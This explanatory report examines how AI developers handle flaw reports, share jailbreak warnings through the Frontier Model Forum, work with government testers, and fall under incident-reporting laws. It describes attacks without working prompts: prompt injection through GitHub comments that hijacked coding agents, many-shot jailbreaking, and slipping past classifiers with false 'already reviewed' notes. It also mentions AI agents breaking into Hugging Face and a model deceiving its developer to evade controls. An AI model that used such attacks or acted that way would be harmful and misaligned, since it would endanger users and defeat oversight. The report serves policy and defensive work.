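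People who report a flaw shared by several companies' products get a better response when the flaw resembles a break-in. In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, published an attack that hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through comments and other text on the GitHub website, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. All three companies paid Guan a bounty, but none published a security advisory or gave the flaw a number in the public vulnerability catalog, according to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, a blog post. If that is right, the companies left their customers to learn about the flaw from Guan.

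### Where flaws are recorded

Several public catalogs and databases record AI flaws, but they accept different kinds.

| Record | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CVE catalog | Security vulnerabilities in particular products | EchoLeak |
| CERT/CC notes | Vulnerabilities in any company's product, including some jailbreaks | Inception |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards, including jailbreaks | A 2026 jailbreak that worked on several models |
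| AI Incident Database | Harmful events, hazards and vulnerabilities | None of the cases above |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Harmful events, hazards and vulnerabilities | Hidden text in Gemini |

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalog matters most to security teams. It gives each vulnerability a number that companies, customers and scanning tools can all use to identify it. Many companies, including Microsoft, assign numbers to flaws in their own products.

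It is less clear which AI flaws should get a CVE number. The CVE Program formed a working group on AI in August 2024, according to Zafran, a security company. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that in October 2025 the group was still drafting guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection qualify. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications built around AI models, not in the models themselves. That description fits EchoLeak, which involved Copilot's access to email and files, better than it fits a jailbreak that only gets a model to give a forbidden answer.

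Relatively few CVE records identify prompt injection as the weakness. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29, although other records may describe similar attacks under broader headings. Companies do use the CVE catalog for AI software that customers install. Expel, a security company, counts 50 CVE records associated with Claude, and Anthropic published advisories for some of them about its coding tool, Claude Code.

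CERT/CC is more willing to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability. It published a note on a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak in January 2025, before it handled Inception. AVID goes further, with entries such as *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via “Technical Field Guide” Tactic* (2026), which describes a way to get AI models to give instructions for making illegal drugs.

The incident databases are useful for finding cases but can be unreliable about what happened. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) classifies the Gemini flaw as an incident that led to significant harm. In the explanation, an AI system wrote that the flaw "has been exploited or is exploitable", but only the first would involve actual harm.

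### The missing figures

Developers publish a few figures about the reports they receive. Meta has given the number of reports and rewards across all its products, and Google has given the number of AI reports for 2024 and the share that led to important improvements. OpenAI's count of rewarded security vulnerabilities is also public, but it leaves out rejected reports, so readers can't use it to work out what share of reports the company accepts.

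These totals don't measure how long a reporter waits for an answer, how long a fix takes, or how many reports a company closes because it can't reproduce the flaw. They also leave out most jailbreaks, which people report through other channels. Anthropic came closest to a promise on speed when it announced, with the return of Fable 5, that it plans to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and start work on the most severe cases as soon as it confirms them.

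AI companies are more specific about flaws they find in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give other software makers 30 days to deal with serious vulnerabilities, down from 90, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. The deadline doesn't apply to reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. OpenAI reserves the right to tell government agencies and coordination centers about a flaw in another company's software without that company's consent. The CVE Program is also testing a scheme that lets leading AI companies assign numbers to some flaws they find in others' products. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, they can publish a record after 72 hours if the supplier doesn't assign its own numbers and nobody else has numbered the flaw.

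Without statistics, outsiders have to judge the companies by published cases, which are a poor sample. When a report leads to a fix, the finder can announce it, perhaps along with a bounty, and the company has little reason to object once the flaw is gone. A finder whose report fails may publish to put pressure on the company, as FireTail did. Aim, Radware and FireTail also sell security products or services, so a striking flaw in a famous chatbot is good advertising for them.

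Ordinary reports are much less likely to become public. Someone who emails a company about a jailbreak and gets no reply, or a polite reply but no fix, has little to publish. Confidentiality rules keep other cases private, including everything participants find in OpenAI's biology bounties. At one point, OpenAI allowed Uzonyi to say only that a report had earned an award. The published cases therefore can't show whether five months is typical for a flaw like EchoLeak or how often companies reject reports like FireTail's.

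AI developers could publish the missing figures without revealing any dangerous prompts. The Zero Day Initiative publishes the dates of each report and release, which let *SoK* calculate the medians for ordinary software. They could do the same for jailbreaks by listing when each report arrived, when staff replied and whether staff changed anything.

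## What do rival developers tell one another?

The main known channel through which rival AI developers warn each other is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose six members signed an agreement on sharing risk information in March 2025. The FMF has since reported that members use the agreement to pass on jailbreaks and other flaws. But its public accounts don't describe any particular warning or give the number sent, so outsiders can't tell how well the channel works.

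### From mandate to agreement

The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 gave it a mandate to create secure ways for companies, governments and other interested groups to share information about AI risks. The members took 20 months to agree on how to do this among themselves, and by then every model that the White House commitments named as the 2023 frontier was out of date. The forum announced that all its members had signed the agreement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated March 28, 2025.

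The FMF had spent about a year of that time working out with members' technical experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protections they needed. It didn't explain what had happened in the first eight months.

Members shared some warnings before they signed. The FMF arranged early briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic published and on OpenAI's reports of people misusing its models, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. One likely example is many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic described in April 2024. An attacker fills a very long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model tends to answer the next harmful question too. Anthropic said it had briefed other developers before publishing.

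A briefing like that lets rivals start on a fix sooner, but the sender gives up little because the information is about to become public anyway. The 2025 agreement could be more valuable because it created a private channel for information that companies may never publish.

### What the agreement covers

The agreement covers three categories of information. The warnings in the last column of this table are invented examples.

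| Category | What it includes | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways to defeat a model's safeguards | A prompt that gets one company's model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and may work on others |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, and signs of who is responsible | The network addresses behind an attempt to steal model weights |
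| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Test results showing that a new model can break into a corporate network unaided |

Companies probably find the third category the hardest to share. A jailbreak is a defect that a company wants to fix anyway, and its rivals may well have the same one. A new capability may have taken months of research, and a company that warns its rivals about one also tells them that the capability is possible and roughly how far behind they are.

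The agreement is narrower than the sharing pledge, which covers trust and safety risks in general. The FMF limited the agreement to major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm would probably not qualify. The pledge also mentions governments, but only FMF members could receive information under the agreement as announced.

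Even the members don't have to share anything. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), written by the FMF's executive director for a congressional hearing that June, calls the agreement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement." The FMF says the agreement enables its signatories to share information. A member could apparently find a serious jailbreak, tell nobody and still comply. The FMF's announcement summarizes the agreement without reproducing its text, so readers can't check whether it contains any firmer duty.

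### Members and outsiders

The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six made the White House commitments and score higher on them than the other ten signatories, which include Cohere, Inflection and Nvidia. Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is not a member, and neither are any startups or smaller companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

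The Inception jailbreak of 2025 worked on the services of five FMF members and three non-members, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. If a member had sent a warning only through the FMF, it would not have reached those three.

Members have some reason to keep the group small. They are more likely to be candid with five companies than with fifty, and a company that believes Chinese developers are copying its models is unlikely to want to send them a list of its weaknesses. But excluding developers also carries a risk, because a jailbreak that gets DeepSeek's model to help with a weapon is as dangerous as one that works on ChatGPT.

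### What members say they have shared

The fullest public account of the exchange so far is the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published on February 16, 2026. The Forum reported that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. It said this had helped the companies make their models safer and more secure.

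The FMF had also used the agreement to produce guidance on dual-use prompts, questions that either a scientist or a terrorist might ask, along with datasets for testing how models respond to them. It intended to say more about these resources later in 2026. It also planned a pilot in which members would share information with companies outside the FMF, starting with other frontier developers.

The update leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the exchange:

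- how many items members shared
- which members contributed, and whether some only received
- how long members took to warn the others after finding a problem
- what any company fixed as a result.

Readers cannot tell from the update whether the "jailbreak repository" is, for example, a collection of 10,000 tested prompts that all six companies add to every week or one company's old spreadsheet.

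The FMF's examples also cover the agreement's three categories unevenly. Vulnerabilities and jailbreaks both belong to the first category, and safety protocols don't clearly belong to any. The FMF gave no example of a shared warning about a dangerous capability, although its general statement implies that members had shared some. The omission is only slight evidence that companies find capabilities hardest to discuss with rivals, because the FMF wasn't trying to give a complete list.

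A House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on AI in June. In written testimony, Meserole put the FMF's funding of security research and evaluations at more than $10 million but gave no figure for warnings. For details of the private channel, Meserole referred Congress to the February update.

### Secrecy and totals

The FMF has good reasons to keep the contents of warnings private. Someone could use a working jailbreak to get help with biological weapons, and even a rough description might help others rediscover it. Companies would also be less willing to admit a flaw to rivals if the admission might reach customers, journalists or lawyers. Some warnings also contain trade secrets, such as how a company's filters work.

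These are much weaker reasons for withholding totals. Suppose, to invent some figures, the FMF announced that its members had exchanged 140 jailbreaks in a year, that five of the six had contributed, and that 60 of the warnings had led another member to change a safeguard. The public would learn a lot about whether the agreement works, without attackers learning anything useful. Google has already published comparable figures for outsiders' reports on its AI.

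The FMF has only six members, so very detailed figures could identify a company. If it reported one attempted theft of model weights in March, for example, journalists would ask which member had called in investigators that month. Annual totals for the whole group would largely avoid this.

Counting warnings also gives members an incentive to send more of them, whether or not they are useful. A member that wanted to look generous could send hundreds of trivial jailbreaks. Meserole told Congress that channels for frontier AI risks should focus on "signal rather than volume", so that important warnings don't get lost. This is a good argument against judging the FMF by the number of items alone, but the number of warnings that led another company to fix something would be much harder to inflate.

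### The exchange on copied models

The best-documented recent exchange of information between the companies concerns distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distills their models secretly and on a large scale, against their terms of service. According to a one-page bill summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

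On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect such copying. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Pooling information makes sense because each company sees only part of a campaign. A developer that wants to copy several American models might spread its questions over thousands of accounts at three companies, and no single account would look very unusual. If the companies compare account records, they may find the same network addresses or payment details at all three. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has also suggested sharing "hashed" prompts, according to Just Security. Hashing turns each prompt into a short code, so companies can check whether they received identical prompts without revealing what customers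 wrote.

The cooperation was limited at first. At the June hearing, two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole said that FMF members had discussed how to identify distillation, but had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to that because of antitrust law. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", Meserole added.

#### Do companies share mainly when it pays?

One could conclude from this that companies cooperate most readily when their own revenue is at stake. Copying hurts them directly, because a competitor can offer similar abilities for much less without paying for the research. But a company gains little when a rival's chatbot gets better at refusing to help with a poison.

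The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The companies designed their agreement around weapons and cyberattacks, and the FMF reported that they had shared jailbreaks two months before Bloomberg's report on distillation. Copying is also a safety problem because, as Meserole pointed out, the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If its developer then releases the weights, anyone can run it without a filter. The companies therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to act, and the exchange can't show which mattered more.

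Public information is also a poor guide to what companies share most. Companies that want help from Washington benefit from a story about American companies uniting against Chinese copying, so people familiar with the matter have a reason to talk to reporters, but nobody has a similar reason to leak a warning about nerve agents.

A fairer test would look at warnings that put the sender at a disadvantage, such as news of a dangerous capability that rivals didn't know was possible. The FMF has not described any such warnings. Yearly totals for each of the agreement's three categories would also help. Many reports of vulnerabilities and almost none of capabilities would suggest that commercial interest limits what companies share.

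### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, an accommodation few independent researchers could expect.

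Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help testers who posed as criminals, including with drug synthesis and biological weapons. OpenAI reported that the Claude models resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

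This exercise is much easier to assess than the FMF's private channel because the companies named the models and published their methods and findings. It is also some evidence that companies don't share only what suits them commercially, since each let its closest rival publish unflattering results about its products. The companies did benefit, though, including by gaining credit for openness.

The exercise covered only models that were already public, so it couldn't catch a danger before release. It also depended on goodwill between two fierce competitors. That summer, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI run safety tests.

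### Does competition law prevent sharing?

Even a conversation about safety can be risky under antitrust law, because it can easily stray into topics that competitors shouldn't discuss. An engineer who warns a rival that a model due out in March can design toxins also reveals when a product will launch and what it can do.

Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't cooperate more. How the law applies depends heavily on the facts of each case, so company lawyers can't simply tell researchers to call their counterparts at a rival. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for advice in advance, but the answer often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and when the article was published they had issued none on AI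 security.

The article's authors acknowledge that they are not neutral. They drafted an earlier exemption proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors of the current bill. But they concede that existing law presumably permits some sharing about AI security, and that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. They cite no case in which anyone sued AI developers for exchanging safety warnings.

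The legal risk is greater when companies agree to act together than when they only exchange facts. Suppose three companies have models that are equally good at finding software vulnerabilities. Each might want to restrict its model to trusted customers for a few months, partly to delay copying by Chinese developers. But if one company releases its model to everyone, those developers can copy it, and the other two will have lost sales without delaying the copying. The restriction therefore works only if all three agree to it.

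Such an agreement could look to a court like competitors conspiring to limit supply. Courts treat some such agreements as illegal "per se", meaning the companies can't defend them by showing they had good reasons. Even when courts weigh the reasons, public safety arguments have had little success, according to Just Security.

The FMF's record fits this distinction. Its members shared jailbreaks without an antitrust exemption, but they were cautious about identifying distillation and, as of June, had not discussed countering it. Antitrust law may explain why the agreement took so long and why members avoid joint action. It is a poor excuse for withholding information about a dangerous jailbreak, because the FMF has had a legal framework for sharing such warnings since March 2025.

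#### OpenAI's position

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. The three companies had been in talks for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane cited airlines as an example of competitors that help each other with safety.

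This is hard to reconcile with what Meserole told Congress three months earlier on behalf of an organization to which OpenAI belongs. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI and Meserole were talking about different things. OpenAI said on the same day that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, whereas Meserole was discussing joint action against companies that copy models.

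Both also had reasons to present the law as they did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown three days before Lehane spoke, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported the idea. If OpenAI had then said it needed permission from Congress to cooperate, it might have seemed to be stalling. Companies that want legal protection, however, benefit if Congress believes the risk of a lawsuit is high. Schiff's list of the bill's supporters includes Google but not OpenAI, although it ends with "and others".

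#### The Banks–Schiff bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about certain AI risks without violating antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

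The bill covers six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, copying or weaponizing AI in a way that threatens national security
- AI that substantially helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- AI that makes it much harder for people to monitor it, control it or shut it down
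- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these dangers
- unauthorized access to AI that could lead to them, or that benefits one of the four countries.

To claim the exemption, a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with one of these risks. Under the bill, this means that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action served another purpose. Companies receiving information would need internal controls on its use for anything else. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

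The "exclusive purpose" test could cause trouble in the case the sponsors emphasize, distillation. American companies want to stop distillation to protect both national security and their own sales. A Chinese developer's customer who lost access to several American models at once could argue that the commercial purpose was more than insubstantial, and the companies would have to prove otherwise.

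The bill may also fail to protect joint bans on suspicious customers. Its protection for exchanging information explicitly excludes boycotts, and a shared blacklist might count as one. The companies could perhaps rely on the separate protection for agreements that limit the use of AI, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first. The exclusions for boycotts, price-fixing and dividing up markets apply only to exchanges of information, not to agreements to delay or limit AI, even though those agreements would give competitors more opportunity to hurt customers.

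An earlier version gave the authorities more power. In June, Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, offered a similar exemption as an amendment to the House's version of the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required companies to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and would have removed their protection if either agency determined that they were acting unreasonably against competition. The July bill drops the FTC's role and, if the companies prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, requires the Justice Department to show that their actions would probably increase the risks. It also moves theft by foreign countries from fifth to first in the list of risks and adds the word "distilled".

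If passed, the bill would let companies share more, but it sets no deadline for warnings and does not require companies to send them. The public would learn very little from it, because the Justice Department would have to keep notices of coordinated delays secret. Warnings about harms outside the six categories, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide, would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law.

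Supporters of an antitrust exemption for AI developers point to a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained uncertain, partly because the statement didn't bind private plaintiffs. Congress passed an exemption in 2015. A Just Security article argues that this law made companies' legal position much clearer, even though it may have changed little about what was legal. The article gives no figures on whether companies shared more afterward, which would be the best evidence that an AI exemption would help.

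Latta and eight colleagues from both parties introduced the House version of the AI bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. Claims Journal reported on September 15 that the Senate proposal had become part of the annual defense bill, citing one person familiar with the matter. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year. The past tense, and the word "sought" in the headline, suggest that the exemption may have run into trouble since. As of December 3, Congress was still considering what to put in the defense bill, according to The Washington Sun, and it is unclear whether the final version will include the exemption.

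### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a body without government oversight by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

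The authority might improve sharing because it would reportedly set standards for reporting safety incidents, as well as for testing models and certifying auditors. If every developer described a dangerous failure the same way, others could tell more quickly whether their own models had the same problem. The FMF has similar plans to make different reporting systems work together. But a standard for writing reports would not by itself require developers to send them to rivals, and it isn't clear who would receive the reports. If they went only to the authority's staff, the three companies might learn no more about each other's failures than they do now.

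Cohere made the same sharing pledge as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but doesn't belong to the FMF. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere would have less reason to complain if the new authority passed safety warnings to every developer, including those that had no part in writing its rules.

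## What do developers tell governments?

AI developers give governments information by briefing officials voluntarily, letting government staff test their models, and reporting certain incidents as the law requires. Testing has produced the clearest public evidence of companies fixing problems that officials found. But the US government has refused to publish the terms on which it now gets early access to the most powerful models, and the new reporting laws keep individual reports confidential.

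### Briefings, tests and reports

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains why briefings and incident reports serve different purposes. Information sharing is continuous, runs in both directions and aims to prevent harm. For example, a developer might tell an agency about early results from its own red-teaming. Incident reporting runs one way and only follows an event that meets a set definition. The brief also covers incident response, in which mostly the company's own staff contain the damage.

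Testing is voluntary for companies, but it differs from both briefings and legally required reports because officials see for themselves what the model does. A briefing contains only what the company chose to mention, and a required report covers only the events listed in the law.

Briefings still matter, because a developer can see activity on its own servers that no government can. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites a cyberattack that Anthropic discovered through its internal monitoring, in which AI did most of the work and people only supervised. Officials might not have learned how the attackers used the model if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

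The FMF warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in making this argument because they would bear the duty, but the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 supports it. After the government learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, its response led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. That gives companies a reason not to tell officials about future jailbreaks of their models.

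The FMF's information exchange among its members does not yet extend to governments. In May the FMF was still planning to "explore" sharing with them, and it told a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its brief lists nine permitted uses for information that one member receives from another, such as improving safeguards or designing tests, but passing it to a government is not among them. A member can presumably tell officials about its own jailbreaks, but perhaps not about one it learned of from another member.

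### Who lets governments test their models

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. After the institute became CAISI, the companies renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. xAI never made the 2023 White House commitments, so four of the sixteen companies that did have agreements of this kind. If Google and Microsoft received the same credit for sharing with government that Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic, the pass rate would rise from 12.5% to 25%. The announcement doesn't mention Amazon or Meta.

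By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, because a tester who only gets refusals can't find out what the model would do for someone who had broken its safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. However, CAISI describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so a company can apparently receive a finding and leave the flaw in place.

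Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access. In late 2024 it worked with its US counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and the two institutes published their results. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) found that publicly known jailbreaks usually defeated the model's built-in safeguards, a result that a company might prefer to leave out of its own announcement.

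### What the testers found

The most detailed accounts of flaws that government testers found and companies fixed come from two company posts of September 2025.

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI described two security vulnerabilities CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and performs tasks for a user. On their own, the flaws had seemed useless because of OpenAI's other defenses. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

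OpenAI also gave the British institute unusually deep access to its safeguards against biological misuse, including prototypes and details it had not made public. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining the filters.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers. The testers found that they could get past the filters by adding false notes that a person had already reviewed the content. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning part of its safeguards, because a patch would not have fixed the underlying weakness.

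OpenAI's one-day fix was much faster than Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, which took five months. It probably helped that CAISI had a working relationship with OpenAI's engineers before it found anything.

But the companies decided which cases to publish, and when CAISI announced its 40 evaluations, it didn't say how many flaws it had reported, how many the companies had fixed, or how many evaluations covered each developer.

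### The 2026 federal framework

Since June 2026 the US government has had a second and more secretive route to unreleased models. Trump's executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within 60 days. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model"
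- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release, so officials could see a model well over a month before ordinary users do. But 30 days is the maximum, so under the order's text, a company that offered two days of access would be taking part.

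The order covers a narrower range of capabilities than the 2023 sharing pledge, which covers dangerous capabilities of every kind. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

#### What the government has withheld

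The White House said it had finished its AI testing framework on time, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, August 3, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on September 1, as Allen (2026) explains on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the identity of the trusted partners,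 and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege.

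Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide of the records it was withholding. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI labs between June 25 and September 17 that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government said it drew these partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House cyber director's office.

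Customer lists are one of the few things the public knows labs have given the government under this arrangement. These lists may help protect hospitals and banks, but they don't describe what could go wrong with a model.

#### Is the framework voluntary?

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without a basis in existing or new law, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

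The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a licensing system exists in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model more widely after the administration approved it in July.

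The center, a think tank that is harshly critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main point is that, whatever the administration's motives, a company that had just seen a rival lose its best products would find it hard to refuse a polite request. If so, giving officials early access is weak evidence that a company is keeping a voluntary promise, because it might have given them access even if it had promised nothing.

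#### Why this makes companies hard to judge

Two developers could both announce that they cooperate with the federal framework but give officials very different access. One might provide a model with its safeguards switched off for a month, along with every jailbreak its staff have found, while the other provides the public version for two days. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without knowing what the framework asks for and what each company provided.

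A company's silence is just as hard to interpret, because a company that publishes nothing might be obeying nondisclosure rules or might have nothing to report. The order allows for nondisclosure requirements on the access it describes. These seem intended mainly to protect developers' secrets, but the framework might also restrict what a developer can say.

The government has good reason to keep some of this secret. Detailed results of a hacking test could help attackers choose a model, and a list of partners could show them which companies have unusually powerful tools. These reasons hardly apply to the names of participating developers. CAISI publishes the names of companies that have agreed to testing and could add the number of findings and fixes without describing any flaws.

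### Laws that require incident reports

California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require developers to share some of this information with governments. The table shows the main rules for reporting incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
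| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Annual reports from that office |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | No routine publication of reports |

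California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers tampering with model weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

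New York modeled its final law on California's but set a much shorter deadline. The state has already opened registration for developers, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European law covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

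These laws require little in the situation the sharing pledge was mainly written for. Suppose a developer learns that a jailbreak gets its model to give working instructions for making a nerve agent, but nobody has used them. There is probably no incident to report under any of the three laws, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived its developer. Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which injured nobody, would seem to count as an incident in California only if it met the test for deception.

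California does require one kind of warning before anything goes wrong. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are much closer to the sharing pledge than incident reports are. But the state keeps both out of public records, so outsiders can't check how candid developers are in them.

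### Have the laws ended the pledges?

The 2023 signatories said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could best argue that this has happened by starting with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest models to test them adversarially, protect them from theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Those duties match several of the eight commitments. Laws in California and New York also require published safety frameworks and incident reports. The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company could reasonably object to following an old promise alongside three newer laws.

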